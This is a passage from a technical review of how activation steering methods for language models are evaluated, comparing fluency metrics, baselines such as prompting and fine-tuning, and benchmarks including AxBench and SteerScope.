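These perplexity-based measures correlated only weakly with fluency, with no correlation further from zero than 0.13. A multilingual reference model and versions fine-tuned on the target style did little better, with correlations of at most 0.21. GPT-4 was clearly better for sentiment, but its scores also had little correlation with the human fluency ratings for toxicity. This may be because most of the detoxified sentences were about equally fluent, which would leave few differences for any measure to detect.

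Cosine similarity between the rewrite and the original sentence did better. Its correlation with human ratings of preserved content was always positive, and for toxicity in Hindi it was slightly higher than GPT-4's. This is the strongest support from human ratings here for embedding similarity, but it comes from rewrites rather than continuations, and rewrites are supposed to stay close to their source.

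Mir and colleagues proposed masking the words that carry the style as a remedy. Mukherjee and colleagues found that masking lowered the rank correlation for cosine similarity in four of five tasks and left it unchanged in the fifth, although they describe masking as a slight improvement.

Tutone and colleagues' stories give perplexity slightly more support. People tended to give higher ratings to stories with lower perplexity. The strongest rank correlation was −0.23, for effectiveness, which is of little use for choosing between two stories. An LLM judge did not help either, because it gave every AI-written story 5 out of 5 for effectiveness, while people's ratings of the same stories averaged 3.48.

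### Other inexpensive checks

Researchers have several alternatives to perplexity that take little computation. Each can miss a kind of bad text that another would catch.

| Check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition rate | How much a text repeats words or phrases | Garbled text without repetition |
| Gibberish rate | Share of texts that are nonsense | Readable text that is repetitive or off topic |
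| Acceptability classifier | Whether the text is grammatical | Loops of grammatical sentences |
| MAUVE | How closely a set of texts resembles a set by people | Which individual texts are bad |
| SLOR | Probability, adjusted for length and rare words | Loops |

Ranking steering methods by how much repetition they produce can give a different order from ranking them by how much gibberish they produce. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) steered Llama models towards 31 values, such as fairness and tradition, and compared three ways of computing and scaling the vectors.

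| Version | Average length | Repetition | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength set for each input by a classifier | 131.1 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Main direction of difference, fixed strength | 103.6 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Average difference, fixed strength | 43.1 | 15.3% | 11.9% |

The version with the least gibberish has the most repetition. It is also the default, so Zheng and colleagues are presumably describing it when they report a perplexity of 16.05, against 13.98 without steering. They interpret this small increase as minimal degradation, but repetition can keep perplexity low, so a small increase doesn't rule out a problem. The comparison of repetition rates leaves out unsteered text, so it doesn't show how much of the 17.3% repetition rate is due to steering.

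The amount of gibberish also depends on the target value. Across the three versions, steering towards spirituality produced no gibberish, while steering towards truthfulness produced 11.8% gibberish. An average over all the values would hide this difference.

A repetition check can also apply a limit to each text instead of producing an average. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) uses several limits to detect degenerate text, including a repetition rate below 0.25 for single words and below 0.2 for four-word sequences. These limits have to suit the text's length, because a long, well-written paragraph repeats many common words. Repeated four-word sequences are a clearer sign of a loop than repeated single words.

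Blas and colleagues used a classifier trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. They increased the steering strength in steps and stopped when the average score fell below 95% of its unsteered value, or when more than 5% of the replies scored below 90% of that value. The limit on individual replies is useful because a few ruined texts barely change an average. But "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" is grammatical, and a classifier trained on single sentences may not penalise its tenth repetition. They also stopped if the replies stayed identical for three steps in a row, which catches a model stuck on one answer but may miss a loop within a reply.

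MAUVE, which *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) lists as a measure of human-likeness, compares two whole collections of text. It turns each text into an embedding, groups similar embeddings into clusters, and compares how the generated and human texts are distributed among the clusters. A model that wrote the same good wedding paragraph every time would score badly because all its texts would fall into one cluster.

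Macocco and colleagues decided against MAUVE because it needs a suitable collection of human text for comparison. If that collection covers ordinary subjects, steering towards weddings lowers the score even when every text is excellent. A fair comparison needs human texts about weddings written in response to the same prompts, and collecting these for 60 concepts would be expensive.

SLOR, short for syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects a sentence's probability for its length and for how common its words are:

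$$\text{SLOR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ln P(y_t \mid \text{context}) - \ln P(y_t)\right]$$

SLOR adjusts for each word's overall frequency, so a fluent sentence doesn't score worse just for using rare words. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) found that the same systems scored best on SLOR and perplexity. When large language models were excluded, the correlation between the two scores was −0.98. It is negative because a higher SLOR is better, as is a lower perplexity.

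This close agreement doesn't show that either score matches readers' judgement, because both depend on a language model's probabilities. SLOR can even reward a loop more than perplexity does. Suppose "carrot" makes up one word in 100,000 overall. It adds 6.9 to SLOR's sum in a sensible sentence where its probability is 0.01, but 11.4 each time it appears in a loop where its probability is 0.9.

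## Which baselines does a fair comparison need, and do the rankings change?

In Turner and colleagues' toxicity test, activation addition scores better than prompting on toxicity, perplexity and cosine similarity. On AxBench, which uses an LLM judge, prompting scores nearly four times as high as a similar kind of steering vector. The change of metric may explain this reversal, but the two comparisons also use different models, tasks and prompts.

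### What each baseline rules out

A fair comparison needs the unsteered model as a baseline, to show how the text would score without steering. If 60% of a steered model's film reviews are positive, that is weak evidence of an effect when 55% of the unsteered model's reviews are positive too. Both models need the same prompts, sampling settings and scoring model, because changing any of these can change the scores even without steering.

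Comparing steering with a prompt that asks for the same effect shows whether editing the activations was worthwhile, provided the prompt is a serious attempt. On the smaller Gemma 2 model, Yang and colleagues tested prompts that a language model wrote for each concept and a fixed sentence that told the model to include the concept even if it made no sense. On scales from 0 to 2, the model-written prompts raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, while the fixed sentence raised the concept score by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30. A steering method could therefore beat the fixed sentence and still lose to the model-written prompts.

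Fine-tuning matters most as a baseline when the steering method learns from labelled examples. If fine-tuning on the same examples works better, the steering method uses them poorly. Turner and colleagues left out fine-tuning because they wanted to compare only lighter methods. That is reasonable for a vector made from two short prompts, but less so for a method trained on over a hundred examples per concept.

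A random vector tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. It could when the aim is to remove something such as insults, because garbled text contains few of them. Yang and colleagues made their random vector by shuffling the labels, so that both groups contained texts with and without the concept, and then subtracting the averages as usual. Most of the differences between shuffled groups cancel out, so the resulting vector tends to be short, and researchers have to scale it to the length of the real vector for a fair test. Turner and colleagues tried random vectors in GPT-2-XL, but their toxicity and sentiment tables don't include one.

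### One model, two unsteered scores

The prompting and PREADD figures in Turner and colleagues' toxicity table come from Pei and colleagues, who used a different sampling setting (*p* = 1 instead of 0.3) and an older scoring model. Both groups measured OPT-6.7B without steering on 1,000 random prompts from the same collection. The table below lists each method with the unsteered score from its own paper.

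| Source and method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| Turner and colleagues, activation addition | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| Pei and colleagues, unsteered | 0.152 | 49.9 | 0.301 |
| Pei and colleagues, prompting | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| Pei and colleagues, PREADD with a fixed prefix | 0.134 | 51.7 | 0.290 |
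| Pei and colleagues, PREADD with a prefix matched to the prompt | 0.122 | 56.6 | 0.284 |

The unsteered model's perplexity is 41 points higher in one paper than in the other. Differences in sampling and scoring can therefore account for the entire 40.5-point gap between prompting and activation addition.

Compared with the unsteered model in the same paper, prompting raised perplexity by 9% and activation addition by 55%. Similarity fell by 0.007 under prompting and by 0.040 under activation addition. Both scores now favour prompting. These comparisons aren't quite fair either, because at *p* = 1 the unsteered text already contains many odd tokens, so the same damage may raise perplexity by a smaller percentage. Prompting also failed at the task, since it made the text more toxic. Still, these figures show that the published gap is not evidence that prompting damages text more than activation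 addition does.

The toxicity ranking also depends on the baseline. Turner and colleagues report that activation addition on OPT gave 8% less toxicity than the next-best method, PREADD with a matched prefix. But their unsteered toxicity score was also lower than PREADD's. Relative to these separate baselines, activation addition reduced toxicity by 16% and PREADD by 20%.

Pei and colleagues had already warned about sampling in their own table, where FUDGE, a method that reweights token probabilities with a classifier, has a perplexity of 22.1, less than half that of the unsteered model. They explain that FUDGE samples only from the 100 most probable tokens, unlike the other methods. Turner and colleagues repeat the 22.1 without the warning and list the model as GPT-2 Medium, although the figure came from OPT. They also report a similarity of 0.326 for PREADD with a matched prefix, but the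 original table has 0.284. There, 0.326 is that method's toxicity on the most toxic prompts, so they probably copied from the wrong column.

The sentiment results change even more. The task was to continue a negative film review in a positive tone, and the table shows how often each method succeeded.

| Method and model | Unsteered | Steered | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, OPT | 14.1% | 36.5% | 22.4 |
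| PREADD, OPT | 14.1% | 62.4% | 48.3 |
| Activation addition, OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 11.9 |
| Activation addition, Llama 3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 25.2 |

Turner and colleagues describe their result for turning negative reviews positive as state of the art, and their 66.9% success rate is the highest. But it comes from a newer model that succeeded 41.7% of the time without steering. On OPT, activation addition has a higher success rate than prompting but a smaller gain. When turning positive reviews negative on OPT, activation addition has the larger gain, at 25.7 points compared with 13.9 for prompting.

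The unsteered rates of 14.1% and 44.5% are for the same model and task. Turner and colleagues say their unsteered OPT did better in this direction than in the other at several sampling settings, including those Pei and colleagues used, so sampling is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups used different sentiment classifiers, which could explain it. OPT is freely available, so rerunning the prompt with the new settings and classifier would have avoided the problem.

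### Comparing curves instead of single strengths

Even with matching settings, comparing methods at only one strength can mislead. Suppose method A has a target effect of 0.9 and a fluency of 1.6 at one strength, and an effect of 1.3 and a fluency of 0.9 at a higher one. Method B has an effect of 1.1 and a fluency of 1.2. A looks more fluent but less effective than B at the first strength, and more effective but less fluent at the second. Halfway between its two points, A would have an effect of 1.1 and a fluency of about 1.25, so the methods are practically equal.

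A fair comparison needs each method run at many strengths, with target effect plotted against quality. Wu and colleagues did this on AxBench, using the concept score for effect and the relevance score for quality. For every activation method, relevance fell as strength increased. The concept score rose and then fell when they steered an earlier layer, but mostly kept rising when they steered a later one. At any given level of relevance, the highest concept score came from their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect the concept and to steer towards it.

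Prompting and fine-tuning usually give a single point on such a plot. An activation method clearly beats that point if, at some strength, it improves either effect or quality without worsening the other. Prompting can also give a curve, since PREADD with a positive strength amplifies a prompt, although Pei and colleagues found that the text tended to break down at strengths above 2.5.

Some researchers instead set a minimum quality and compare target effects above it. Xenos and colleagues tried this on 50 AxBench concepts, requiring both fluency and relevance to reach a minimum on a scale from 0 to 2. A minimum of up to 1.0 made little difference, as no method lost more than a tenth of its gain over the unsteered model. Above 1.2 the losses grew quickly and were largest for the methods with the strongest effects, so a lenient minimum favours those methods. Above 1.6 no concept remained on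 which every method passed, so the methods could not be compared. They applied no minimum in their main AxBench results.

### From the unsteered model to prompts and fine-tuning

In 2024, the baseline under discussion was still the unsteered model. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, set out four requirements for testing a steering method:

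- Test it on open-ended text, as in real use.
- Take into account how confident the model is in its tokens.
- Make the results comparable across behaviours.
- Compare them with an informative baseline.

Pres and colleagues illustrated their first requirement with a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Llama 2 7B Chat, steered with this vector, agreed to a change in its programming when the question was multiple-choice but not when it was open-ended. They concluded that some steering methods work less well than earlier papers had reported. Their own test only partly meets the first requirement, because it measures the probability that the steered model assigns to answers written by GPT-4. A vector can also do better than the unsteered model without doing any better than a prompt.

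AxBench added prompting and fine-tuning as baselines in 2025. Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards 500 concepts, at two layers in each model. The overall score combines the judge's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency and runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | What it changes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt, which a language model writes for each concept | 0.894 |
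| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained edit | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | The weights, through a small trained add-on | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, through a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Activations, through the difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, through a feature from a separate network | 0.165 |

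The figure for full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model. Prompting's lead also depends on the model. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at the earlier layer (0.633 against 0.698), but on the larger model it scored only 0.630 and 0.401 at the two layers, against about 1.07 for prompting. Steering vectors' scores varied greatly with the layer. On the smaller model, for example, difference-in-means scored 0.297 at one layer and 0.178 at the other.

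Judge errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.894 and 0.239. Yang and colleagues cite a check in which five people each rated 30 AxBench texts. The judge's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another. With so few texts, the check is less reliable for smaller gaps, such as the one between the two lowest scores in the table.

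The low score for sparse autoencoders may be due more to how Wu and colleagues chose the features than to the features themselves. They relied on automatically generated feature descriptions, which they acknowledge are often shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering with the features came close to LoRA but fell short of prompting.

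Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. The objection has some merit if the aim is to learn whether a direction in the activations represents a concept, since a direction can do that without being the best way to steer. But it matters little to someone who wants a chatbot to mention baseball, because the model has already had the training that helps prompting work.

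### What else differs between the two comparisons

The toxicity test and AxBench have little in common, so the change of metric can't take all the credit for the reversal.

| | Turner and colleagues' toxicity test | AxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OPT, a base model | Gemma 2, instruction-tuned |
| Task | Remove toxicity | Add a concept |
| Prompt | A fixed sentence stating that the text is not toxic | Written by a language model for each concept |
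| Steering vector | "Love" minus "Hate" | Average of 72 texts with the concept minus average of 72 without |
| Scores | Toxicity classifier, perplexity, cosine similarity | LLM judge |

Several of these differences should help prompting on AxBench. The toxicity prompt backfired on OPT, but instruction-tuned models follow prompts well. Such models also barely responded to steering vectors in Macocco and colleagues' experiments.

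The ranking of methods may depend as much on the task as on the model. Macocco and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and three activation methods on the same eight models for two tasks. Prompting and fine-tuning gave better results for both concept and fluency when the task was to add a concept, but all three activation methods beat them at removing toxicity, often by a wide margin. An LLM judge measured the target effect in both tasks, so a switch from automatic scores to a judge does not explain the reversal.

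This is the best evidence here in favour of activation steering, but it has gaps. Macocco and colleagues tried to remove only toxicity, and they used ten simple prompts, such as a request to continue the text in a friendlier way. They say more sophisticated prompts might do better. They also report fluency and relevance scores only for the experiment on adding concepts, not for the toxicity task. Text that just repeats the word "and" isn't toxic, so without those scores it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from broken text. Human ratings of fluency and relevance for the detoxified texts would answer this.

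### SteerScope and the cost of a stronger effect

Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on the two Gemma models with their 2026 test suite, SteerScope. It has 15 metrics and covers 23 methods: 19 that edit activations, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. Eleven of the metrics measure side effects, and the researchers plotted their average against the concept score at every strength they tried. On both models, every activation method with a larger target effect than the written prompts also had more side effects.

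The table shows some results for the smaller model on English instructions. All three measures run from 0 to 2, and the changes are relative to the unsteered model.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompts | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
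| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 do worse than the written prompts on all three measures. LoRA, LoReFT and A-PSR have a stronger effect than the prompts but lose more relevance, and A-PSR loses over four times as much as the prompts do. LoReFT counts as fine-tuning in AxBench but as activation steering in SteerScope, so a claim that fine-tuning beats activation steering depends partly on which group LoReFT is put in.

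The average of the eleven side effects gives equal weight to fluency, mathematics and each of two measures of social bias. Few users would choose those weights, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked, for each set, whether any other method had both a larger target effect and fewer side effects than the written prompts. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no other method did so in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger. When they drew weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figures fell to 89% and 92%.

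This result means only that no method beat prompting on both counts at once. Someone who needs a stronger effect than the prompt gives, and can accept less relevant replies, might reasonably prefer A-PSR. Steering also has a strength setting that is easy to turn up, and a prompt has no such setting.

### Beating prompting on the overall score

A-PSR comes from *Steer Like the LLM*, which treats a prompt as a kind of activation steering. The researchers ran a model on the same reply with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. They found that the prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. A-PSR therefore calculates the push for each token:

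$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the activation at one token, *z* is the steering vector, and α is the overall strength. *w* and *b* determine how strongly to steer each token, and λ is zero where no steering is needed. The method makes this edit at every layer. In training, it adjusts *z*, *w* and *b* so that the edits imitate the effect of the prompt. The researchers can leave out replies in which the prompt failed, so the method may do better than the prompt it learns from.

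The choice of metric changes how A-PSR compares with prompting. Yang and colleagues report that A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. It expressed the concept more strongly, although relevance was lower on the smaller model. The paper's plots also show that this stronger effect came with more side effects.

The way the overall score combines its parts helps explain this. Suppose every prompted reply gets 1 for concept and 2 for both relevance and fluency, so the overall score is 1.5. A steering method always gets 2 for concept and fluency, but gets only 1 for relevance on half its replies. Those replies have an overall score of 1.5 and the others have 2, for an average of 1.75. The steering method scores higher even though half of its replies only loosely fit the question. The overall score also leaves out exam accuracy, social bias and the other side effects SteerScope measures.

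### Choosing the strength with the judge's own score

AxBench and SteerScope both use the judge's overall score to choose the steering strength and to report the result. AxBench chooses among 14 strengths for each concept using five instructions, then tests on five others. SteerScope chooses one strength per method using the same texts on which it reports results, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

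The size of this bias depends mainly on how many texts are used to choose the strength. If 14 strengths were equally good and their errors were independent, the best observed average would be about 1.7 standard errors too high. Suppose the overall scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. An average over five texts then has a standard error of 0.36, and reporting the winning score on those same five texts would inflate it by about 0.6. That is more than twice the score of difference-in-means on AxBench, so AxBench needs its separate test instructions. With SteerScope's 5,000 texts per strength, the standard error is about 0.01 and the inflation about 0.02. The true inflation is somewhat higher because texts about the same concept resemble one another, but it is still too small to affect the main ranking.

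Wu and colleagues' procedure has only five noisy scores for each strength, so it will often miss the best strength, and the method then scores lower than it could. Using separate test instructions doesn't make the choice more accurate. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to choose on AxBench, so this lowers only the activation methods' scores. Jørgensen and Hansen reduced the problem by choosing each feature's strength on 15 instructions at a time and averaging over many such splits.

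The tuning also gives activation methods an advantage, because they get 14 attempts to produce text that the judge scores highly, while the prompt gets one. A fairer test would have a language model write 14 prompts for each concept and use the one that scores best on the same instructions.
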